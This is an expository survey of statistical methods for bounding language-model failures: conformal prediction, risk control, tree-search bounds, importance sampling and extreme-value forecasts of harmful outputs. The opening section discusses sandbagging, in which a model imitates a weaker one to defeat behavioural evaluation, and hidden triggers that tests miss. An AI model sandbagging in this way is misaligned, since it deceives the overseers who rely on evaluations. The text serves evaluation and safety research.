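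Mahran also proves when a tester will notice that a model fails to make a necessary distinction. Suppose a medical chatbot cannot tell a question about 10 milligrams of a drug from one about 100 milligrams. It must give both the same answer, so if no single answer is right for both, it gets at least one question wrong. The tester is certain to find the error only by asking both questions. A tester who puts them in one class called "dosage" and tries a single example may see a correct answer and miss the error.

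Sandbagging is the opposite case, in which a model that makes finer distinctions than its evaluator can ignore them and imitate a weaker model. No behavioural test can reveal an exact imitation. Mahran concludes that behavioural evaluation can show that a model makes a distinction, but cannot show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates.

An additional monitor helps only if it can distinguish two inputs that the existing monitors cannot. For a coverage grid, this means that a new dimension has to split some of the existing combinations. Adding language would do so, but adding "formal or informal" would achieve little if the writing style already determined whether an input was formal. Testers can add only dimensions that somebody has thought of, which is little help against a hidden trigger. They also can't tell from a pass that a dimension is missing because, as Mahran points out, a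 pass from an evaluator that is too coarse looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

A tester can therefore use coverage to find gaps in a test suite, and can bound the failure rate by sampling within the classes and weighting them by use. This bound applies to untested inputs only as a group. A bound of 1% allows up to one in a hundred prompts to fail and doesn't identify which ones. To conclude from a passed test that a particular untested prompt is safe, the tester would need to know that every prompt in its class gets the same verdict. The tester would have to prove this, because more passed tests cannot establish it.

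## Do conformal guarantees hold when the possible answers cannot be listed?

A set claim gives users more information than a failure rate because it includes a list of answers to their own question. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, is the standard method for making such claims. It treats the model as a black box and works however often the model is wrong. But its original form checks every possible answer, which is easy for ten digits but impossible for 10^654 responses.

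### Split conformal prediction for a classifier

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs calibration examples, which are inputs with known labels that the model did not see in training. The tester chooses an error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and then takes four steps:

1. Give each of the $n$ calibration examples a score for how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label.
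2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every label and report all labels that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose a tester has nine calibration pictures of digits, with scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.64. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.9 = 9, which is 0.64. The classifier then gives a smudged new picture a 50% probability of being a 3, 40% of being an 8 and 6% of being a 5. These labels score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.94, and every other digit scores higher, so the system reports "3 or 8".

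The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, which *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. The new picture's correct label also has a score, although the tester doesn't know which label is correct. If all ten pictures are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 0.64 only if it ranks highest, which happens 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the set contains the correct digit.

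This argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy or the number of labels. A poor classifier gets a high threshold and reports large sets. In the worst case it reports all ten digits, which is useless even though the correct digit is always included. With text, the problem is in the fourth step, because nobody can compute the score of every possible response.

### A guarantee on average

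The 90% is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of pictures are neat and 10% are smudged, and the sets contain the right digit for 98% of the neat pictures but only 18% of the smudged ones. The average is still 90%, so the guarantee holds, but it is of almost no benefit to someone with bad handwriting.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, as Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*. A tester who happens to draw nine easy pictures will set the threshold too low. With nine pictures, there is a 13% chance that the sets are right less than 80% of the time. With 999 pictures, the sets are usually right between 88% and 92% of the time.

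### Sampling answers instead of listing them

One way to keep the list of possible answers short is to apply conformal prediction to each token in turn, since the vocabulary can be listed. But the guarantee weakens with every token. *COVER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $(1-\alpha)^L$ for a text of $L$ tokens. At 99% per token ($\alpha = 0.01$), the guarantee for a 128-token response is 28%.

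Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, sampled whole responses instead. Their system draws a response from the model and adds it to the set unless it is too similar to one already there or its estimated quality is too low. The system repeats this until its estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable response is high enough, or until it reaches a fixed limit on draws.

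This procedure has three thresholds, for similarity, quality and confidence. The tester tries many combinations of thresholds on calibration prompts and counts how often the resulting set contains no acceptable response. The tester then uses a binomial calculation, like the one behind the Clopper-Pearson bound, to find the combinations whose miss rate is convincingly below the target. The resulting claim has a confidence level as well as an error rate, for example 95% confidence that at least 90% of new sets will contain an acceptable response.

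Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, with a limit of 20 responses per prompt. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. A generated X-ray report counted as acceptable if an auxiliary model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report, so this guarantee also depends on a judge.

The tokens in a response depend on one another, but this does not violate exchangeability. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that only the questions, each taken together with its whole series of sampled answers, have to be exchangeable.

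The limit on samples is a bigger problem. If each response has a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven responses are enough for a 90% chance of at least one acceptable response. If the chance is 5%, it takes 45. If the model never produces an acceptable response, no number of samples is enough. When no combination of thresholds meets the target, Quach and colleagues' method returns no answers.

Shahrokhi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 attempts on about 85% of the problems in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so no method could get the error rate below about 15% without sometimes declining to answer. Quach and colleagues' method declined every problem until the permitted error rate reached 20%, partly because its filters sometimes discard correct answers. Shahrokhi and colleagues instead predict how many attempts each problem will need and decline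 only the problems predicted to exceed the limit.

### The "everything else" label

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a label to the set that stands for every answer the model has not produced. A set might then be "1912, 1913 or everything else". Such a set always covers the correct answer, so it satisfies the guarantee at any error rate. It is equivalent to a digit classifier reporting all ten digits, so the aim is to use the extra label as rarely as possible.

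Suppose sampling finds a correct answer for 70% of questions, and the developer wants 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of sets contain or cover a correct answer. Listed answers can supply at most 70 percentage points. The other 20 must come from questions where sampling found no correct answer, so the label for unlisted answers must appear on at least 20% of all questions. Reaching that minimum requires the system to identify questions where sampling failed. If it adds the label at random, only 30% of the labels will fall on those questions on average, so it has to label two thirds of all questions.

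To decide where the label belongs, Noorani and colleagues estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. They use an estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If $N_1$ answers have appeared exactly once in $t$ samples, the estimated missing mass is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{N_1}{t}.$$

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving "1912" four times, "1913" and "1914" twice each, and "1915" and "1921" once each. Two of the ten answers appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 2/10, or 20%. This works because if we set aside one of the ten answers at random, there is a 20% chance that it is "1915" or "1921" and so doesn't appear among the other nine. The next answer should be new about as often.

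Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass. The estimate is $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice, and here it equals 4 percentage points. The system keeps sampling while this estimate is large, so it takes more samples on questions where they are likely to help.

The rest of the method is split conformal prediction. An answer that the model has produced scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" scores 2 minus the missing mass. "Everything else" therefore scores higher than any listed answer, and enters the prediction set only when the threshold is above 1 and the missing mass is large enough. Poor estimates make the sets less useful but do not invalidate the guarantee, because the threshold comes from calibration questions with known answers.

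In the experiments, two older methods used the label more often than the new method did at the same average number of samples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a coverage target of 95%, the new method used it on 16% of questions, Quach and colleagues' method on 70%, and a later variant on 61%. On questions about dates, with a target of 70%, the figures were 25%, 32% and 51% respectively. Noorani and colleagues added the label to the older methods, which were not designed to use one, to allow the comparison.

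The Good-Turing estimate did much worse in Azizi's *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026). Across 29 combinations of model and question set, Noorani and colleagues' calibration step added the label to 85% of questions and reached 99% coverage, against a target of 90%. In pairs of questions where only one was missing its correct answer, the estimate picked out that question 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A detector that Azizi trained for this purpose picked it out 78% of the time and needed the label on 46% of questions.

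This is probably because the missing mass measures how likely the model is to give a new answer, and a model that has learned a wrong date can repeat it fifty times. The estimate is then zero, although the correct answer has never appeared. Noorani and colleagues tested mostly reasoning problems, where mistakes may be more varied than on the factual questions that made up much of Azizi's test.

### The ceiling on coverage

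Without the extra label, coverage cannot exceed the share of questions for which sampling finds an acceptable answer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call the remaining share the minimum achievable risk level. They estimate it from $n$ calibration questions as

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i,$$

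where $\ell_i$ is 1 if none of the sampled answers to question $i$ is acceptable, and 0 otherwise. If sampling fails on 600 of 2,000 questions, the level is 30%. Their calibration rule actually requires one more failure in the sum than this formula includes, but with 2,000 questions the difference is only 0.05 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, sampling 20 answers per question. Coverage typically met the target when the permitted error rate was above the estimated minimum and missed it when the rate was below. Sampling more answers lowered the minimum, but each additional answer helped less.

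Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, separate the two ways that a set can miss. Either no sampled answer is correct, or the filter discards every correct one:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{none sampled}) + P(\text{all discarded} \mid \text{some sampled}) \times P(\text{some sampled}).$$

If sampling fails on 7.6% of questions and the filter fails on 5% of the rest, the total failure rate is 12.2%. A better filter can remove only the 4.6 points that come from the filter discarding answers.

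Their measurements also show how much the ceiling depends on the judge, which counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer. With the strictest requirement, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave no correct answer to 13.5% of trivia questions after five samples and 7.6% after 20. With the loosest requirement, the figure after 20 samples was 0.4%. Loosening the requirement therefore raised the ceiling by more than taking four times as many samples did, even though it did not improve the answers.

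Azizi tested the ceiling with a coverage target of 90% and 50 sampled answers per question. In 16 of the 18 main combinations of model and question set, coverage equalled the ceiling to the last reported digit, and only two combinations reached 90%. Coverage averaged 65% across 30 combinations, which included two larger models.

| Questions | Model | Samples | Questions with an acceptable answer | Source |
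|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 25 | about 85% | Shahrokhi and colleagues |
| TriviaQA, loosest judge | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 99.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| TriviaQA, strictest judge | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 92.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 50 | 81.1% | Azizi |
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 50 | 53.3% | Azizi |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | 50 | 36.7% | Azizi |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 E4B | 50 | 20.7% | Azizi |

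These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages don't show how well the best systems would do. In Azizi's tests, the share of questions with an acceptable answer rose only from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for a version with four times as many parameters. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether sampling would succeed. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions the classifier selected, still below the target.

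Output size affects conformal guarantees, though it did not affect bounds on failure rates. If SimpleQA offered four options per question, a system could reach any coverage target by reporting more options, up to all four. A system that generates answers can list only those it has sampled, so its coverage is limited by how often the samples include a correct answer. To go higher, it would have to add "everything else" to the list. Whatever the output size, a tester can still use passes and fails to bound how often the samples miss, but that bound does not give a user a list of answers to choose from.

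### Bounding an average loss

Safety often doesn't require a list of answers. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, bounds the average of any loss that falls as a system becomes more cautious. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases, let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The developer chooses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

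$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ is the worst possible loss, and it stands in for the new example's unknown loss. Under exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ examples, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct label and 0 otherwise, the method is split conformal prediction.

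One of their tests used a model that marks the pixels belonging to polyps, growths in the gut. A more cautious setting marks more pixels and so misses fewer polyp pixels. With 1,000 calibration pictures and a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed, the model missed 9.87%. Even a picture of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3,010 possible sets of marked pixels, but the formula does not use this number.

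*CORA* (2026) uses the method for agents that operate a phone. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries it out on its own only if the score is at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 when a harmful action goes ahead. With 999 calibration actions and a limit of 1%, the developer picks the highest threshold at which at most nine harmful calibration actions would have gone ahead, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%.

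*CORA* describes this as a guarantee that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula bounds harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals autonomously, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

A limit of 0.1% would take at least 999 calibration actions with no harmful ones going ahead, compared with the 2,995 trials without a failure needed for a bound at 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee is weaker, however, because it averages over the calibration data as well as the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. A developer with an unlucky calibration sample can therefore deploy a system that exceeds the limit.

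A limit on average harm can also allow severe failures. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) combines a helpful model with a cautious rule and limits how much more harmful the chosen answers are, on average, than the safer alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 3. The helpful model alone averaged 0.68. With a limit of 0.30, the system kept 63% of the model's helpfulness and sent about 72% of requests to the cautious rule. But with an average of 0.30, 10% of answers could still score the maximum of 3.

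*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents' tool calls. If only 2% of calls contain a bank account number, a 1% limit on the overall failure rate would allow half of those numbers to be wrong. The paper's method sets a separate threshold and limit for each type of field, so harmless email texts cannot offset stolen payments in an overall average.

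Risk control can also fail if extra caution can increase the loss. Suppose a medical system removes doubtful claims from its answers, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. An answer with one true claim and one false claim has a loss of 50%, but removing the true one raises it to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses of this kind, the expected loss can be almost as high as the maximum, whatever limit the developer chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the method can still work if it is stable, which roughly means that adding one example barely changes the result.

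### Sets that contain harmful answers

A conformal guarantee applies to the set of answers as a whole, not to each answer in it. A classifier's extra labels are usually harmless, but a generator's extra answers may be dangerous instructions that someone follows. Adding answers makes the set more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a dangerous one. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being dangerous, a set of five has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one that is.

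The developer can calibrate for the opposite property, that nothing in the set is unacceptable. Quach and colleagues do this for individual sentences, choosing a confidence threshold so that, with a stated probability, every selected sentence is correct. Conformal risk control can do the same for harm by assigning a loss of 1 whenever the set contains a harmful answer. Both guarantees can be met trivially, the first by always reporting "everything else" and the second by reporting nothing. Li and colleagues warn that even partial filtering, which removes only unsupported claims, can leave an answer too vague to be useful.

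### When new data differ from the calibration data

In the example of neat and smudged pictures, coverage was 90% because only a tenth of the pictures were smudged. If half the pictures are smudged in deployment, coverage falls to 58%, even with the same classifier and threshold. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a standard remedy for this mismatch between testing and deployment. If the developer knows how the mix has changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common.

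The developer can also cause the mismatch by updating the model. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a model that is known to be safe and use its past responses to limit the risk of a new one. If $\pi_0$ is the old model and $\pi_1$ the new one, the new model's expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\ell(x,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right],$$

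where $a$ is a response to the prompt $x$. A harmful response that the new model is three times as likely to give therefore counts three times. Prinster and colleagues use calibration to choose a cap on this ratio, then reject some of the new model's responses so that the system stays within the cap.

The ratio can become very large for long outputs. If the new model is 10% more likely to write each token of a 128-token response, it is about 200,000 times as likely to write the whole response. A single harmful response with that weight would outweigh the rest of the calibration data. The cap prevents this, but it may keep the system so close to the old model that the update brings little benefit.

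Prinster and colleagues' correction also assumes that the prompts come from the same source as before. An attacker who searches for a harmful prompt after calibration deliberately violates that assumption, and the developer has no ratio to correct for it. Recalibrating on new data restores Rahman and colleagues' guarantees, but somebody first has to notice the change and label enough new cases.

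## Can failures too rare to sample be bounded?

A tester who records only passes and fails needs about three billion trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. But a language model also computes a probability for every token it might write next. A tester who can read those probabilities can work out the risk of responses that would never turn up in a sample.

A failure can be rare because the model seldom gives the bad response, or because users seldom send the prompt that causes it. If the response is rare, the tester can search the possible responses to a given prompt. If the prompt is rare, the tester has to find it or predict its effect from other prompts.

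### Searching the tree of responses

A model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty text, and each token the model could write next starts a new branch. Wadhwa and colleagues' method, BEAVER, explores one such tree at a time. At each step, it picks an unfinished text, runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and checks each extended text against the safety property. It keeps the texts that satisfy the property and discards the rest.

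Discarding a text is valid only for safety properties in the narrow sense, where nothing later in the text can undo a violation. "The response gives the correct dose" is not such a property if the model may correct itself in the next sentence.

At any point, the finished safe texts give a lower bound on the probability of a safe response. The unfinished texts might all turn out to be safe, so adding their probability gives an upper bound:

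$$P_{\text{low}} = \sum_{s \text{ finished}} \mu(s), \qquad P_{\text{high}} = P_{\text{low}} + \sum_{s \text{ unfinished}} \mu(s).$$

A toy model has three options at each step: write a safe token and continue, write a bad token, or end the response. Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 at the first step, and 0.29, 0.01 and 0.70 after a safe token. The second step therefore adds 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 to the probability of a finished text and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the probability of a bad one, and leaves a probability of 0.90 × 0.29 = 0.261 that the text is unfinished.

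| | Finished and safe | Unfinished | Bad | Bounds on the probability of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| After one step | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.98 |
| After two steps | 0.71 | 0.261 | 0.029 | 0.71 to 0.971 |

After two steps, the tester has proved that the probability of a bad response is between 2.9% and 29%. If every later step had the same probabilities as the second, the bounds would converge to 3.3%.

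The bounds are provably correct. Every prefix of a safe response is itself safe, so the search never discards the beginning of a safe response. Each safe response is therefore either among the finished texts or a continuation of an unfinished one. The combined probability of a text's continuations is at most the probability of the text itself, so the upper bound cannot be too low.

In a real model, one step can add 150,000 unfinished texts. BEAVER extends the most probable unfinished text first, since that text contributes most to the gap between the bounds. To save memory, it drops very unlikely texts but counts their probability in the upper bound, as though they would all end safely.

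### Results on 12 models

Wadhwa and colleagues ran the search on 12 open-weight models, with at most 100 network runs per prompt. They tested for leaked email addresses, insecure code, toxic text and agreement with stereotypes, and capped responses at 16 to 48 tokens. Most of the prompts included instructions to misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the search proved that at least 10% of the model's responses to it would be violations.

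| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Stereotypes | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 8% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69% | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 41% | 61% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 57% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 66% | 10% | 82% | 2% |
| Range over all 12 models | 9% to 69% | 5% to 57% | 0% to 82% | 0% to 65% |

Most of the 12 models did well on some tests and badly on others, so a single safety score would hide a lot.

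The low percentages are hard to interpret. Phi-4 has no risky prompts in the last two columns, but the search used 99 of its 100 runs on average in those columns, so the bounds were still far apart on most prompts when it stopped. Those prompts may be safe, or the search may have run out of budget before it found violations. Wadhwa and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.2 3B looks good because the search ran out of budget.

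BEAVER was also compared, on six of the models, with a sampling method that had ten times the budget. On average, BEAVER proved 25% of the coding prompts risky, while sampling proved 9%. The figures were 7% and 2% for stereotypes, and 10% and 4% for toxic text. On email addresses, where responses had at most 16 tokens, the two methods did equally well.

But the sampling was unusual in that it added up the probabilities of the different responses drawn, so a response that came up ten times counted only once. Ordinary statistics would extract more information from the same data. A budget of 1,000 network runs is enough for 31 responses of 32 tokens. If 9 of them were violations, an exact one-sided bound would put the violation probability above 16% at 95% confidence. So the experiment shows that tree search is a more efficient way to get a proof, but not that sampling would miss risks of this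 size.

Proofs about individual prompts can also support a claim about many prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues added each of 50 randomly drawn adversarial prefixes to one email prompt and ran the search on each version. The search proved 29 versions risky for Llama 3.2 3B and 21 for Qwen3 4B, which gives Clopper-Pearson intervals of 43% to 72% and 28% to 57%, respectively, for the share of risky versions.

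### How small a risk can tree search rule out?

A 10% chance of a violation is too high to count as rare. To show that violations are rare, the tester needs a low upper bound on the probability of harm, and so must generate almost all of the probable responses to the end. In these experiments, the texts that BEAVER dropped to save memory had a total probability of 2% to 8% on average, depending on the task. Any of them could have been harmful, so the average upper bound could not fall below those figures.

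More computation would help, but the amount needed depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. Suppose a model is perfectly safe on some prompt, and its response involves 20 choices between two equally likely wordings, which gives about a million equally likely responses. To prove that the chance of harm is below one in a million, tree search has to cover nearly all of them, which takes about a million network runs. Sampling would need three million safe responses for the same bound at 95% confidence, so tree search takes less computation and also gives a proof. With 40 such choices, there are about a trillion responses, so tree search needs about a trillion runs, while sampling still needs three million responses.

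Output size limits this kind of guarantee, but the limit depends on how many responses the model is likely to give rather than how many it could give. Tree search works best when responses are short or nearly predetermined. On a set of maths problems whose answers were short formulas, BEAVER needed only 25 runs per problem to bound Qwen3 4B's average chance of a correct answer between 34.3% and 35.6%. Lowering the temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable, shrank the gap from 1.3 percentage points to 0.1.

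### Lower bounds on harm

A tester who only wants to prove that harm is possible doesn't need to finish the safe responses. Nazeri and colleagues steer the search towards harmful ones. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt, average the model's internal activity over each group, and use the difference between the averages as a direction that points towards harm. The search then favours probable texts that move the model's internal activity in this direction. Whenever a text becomes harmful, the program adds its probability to the bound. A poor direction makes the search find less harm, but the bound is still correct because the program checks each text before counting it.

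This search and ordinary sampling each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling usually produced no harmful response, which put the probability of harm between 0 and an upper limit that ranged from about 4% to 28% across experiments. In most of these cases, tree search proved a lower bound above zero. The highest lower bound was about 0.6 in a million in one experiment with a small Llama model and 1.3 in a million in another.

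A lower bound on the probability of harm can refute a safety claim but never support one. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a harmful response to a prompt is below one in 10 million. A proved lower bound of 6 in 10 million shows that the claim is false. The same bound would neither refute nor support a claim of less than one in a million, because the true probability in the experiment that produced this bound could be anywhere from 6 in 10 million to about 5%.

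The proved bound can also be far below the true probability. In one experiment with a larger Llama model, 10% of the sampled responses were harmful, and the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 2.7% to 23.5%. Tree search proved only that the probability was at least 6 × 10^-16. The search had explored a few harmful texts that were each very unlikely, while sampling found the common ones, so a tester who has both methods should use both.

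### Sampling from a less safe model

The tester can also make the harmful responses more common. Importance sampling draws responses from a second model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. If $p(s)$ is the probability that the original model writes response $s$, $q(s)$ is the probability that the second model writes it, and $h(s)$ is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for others, the estimate from $k$ responses is

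$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, h(s_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the second model gives it 20% of the time. In 500 draws from the second model, the response appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0005/500, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, there is a 95% chance that the response never appears.

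Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* why a single response per prompt is not enough. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

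To build the less safe model, they weaken the internal activity associated with refusing. They can also blend this model's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Both adjustments keep $q$ close to $p$, so that no single response gets an enormous weight. The method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

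Below that level, Angell and colleagues' experiments provide little check on the estimates. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful, which are the requests where harm is rarest.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on much rarer events. The researchers trained the second model by adjusting the original's weights, and chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether a particular token appears in the response. For events of this type with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the estimates for events below 10^-7 were typically within a factor of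 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but the models were small and the events much simpler than "the response is harmful".

Importance sampling is unreliable when the second model rarely produces a common form of the failure. Suppose the original model writes harmful response A with probability 1 in a million and harmful response B with probability 9 in a million, for a total of 10 in a million. The second model writes A half the time but B only 10 times in a million. In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value. In the other 0.5%, B appears and the estimate jumps to about 1,800 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all runs is correct, but almost every tester who used it would underestimate the risk.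 Repeating the test would probably give the same wrong answer and make the tester more confident in it.

No second model avoids this in general, because its probabilities also have to add up to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. If the unknown harmful responses are among those that became less likely, the tester needs more samples than with the original model. Importance sampling is efficient when the tester has guessed correctly what the failures look like, but the samples can't confirm that the guess was complete.

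### Forecasting the worst prompt

All of these methods examine one prompt at a time, but a service may receive a billion prompts a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test on a few prompts to predict how bad the worst of many will be. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

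They first measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when every sampled response is safe, because a prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 is closer to causing trouble than one with a probability of one in a billion. They then convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

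$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The tester fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, the tester sets $S$ to $1/n$ and reads the score off the line.

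The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The line predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19.

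| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A model that looks safe on 1,000 prompts could therefore have a prompt among the next million that works for one user in 15. The forecast is also sensitive to the few scores it is based on. If the figure at 1,000 prompts were 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

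### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts per topic. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when predicting the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900.

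The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The accurate 72% were each within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a system look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A bound with 95% confidence would be too low at most 5% of the time, so even the straight-line forecasts are best guesses rather than bounds.

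Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because a single run of the network can compute this. A model could express the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

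They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a failure. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, it is 63%. These forecasts were off by about 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

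They separate the forecast's error by source. Random variation in the test set usually makes the forecast somewhat too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' results, where most errors were overestimates. If the true scores curve away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most serious problem arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in use, because the forecast is then too low.

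This can happen even when both sets of prompts come from the same source. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual code, and the model answers each of these harmfully half the time. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The line then describes only ordinary prompts. It might predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts will get a harmful answer 1.7% of the time, although about ten of them will get one half the time. No method of drawing the line can fix this if the scores of ordinary prompts carry no information about the coded ones.

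Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to be more predictable. During training, they repeatedly use a small part of a large set of tasks to forecast the worst scores in the whole set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They allow only changes that lower a task's risk score, which discourages the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous. The training cut the average squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze with rare traps. But the developer still needs a training set large enough to contain the rare kinds of task.

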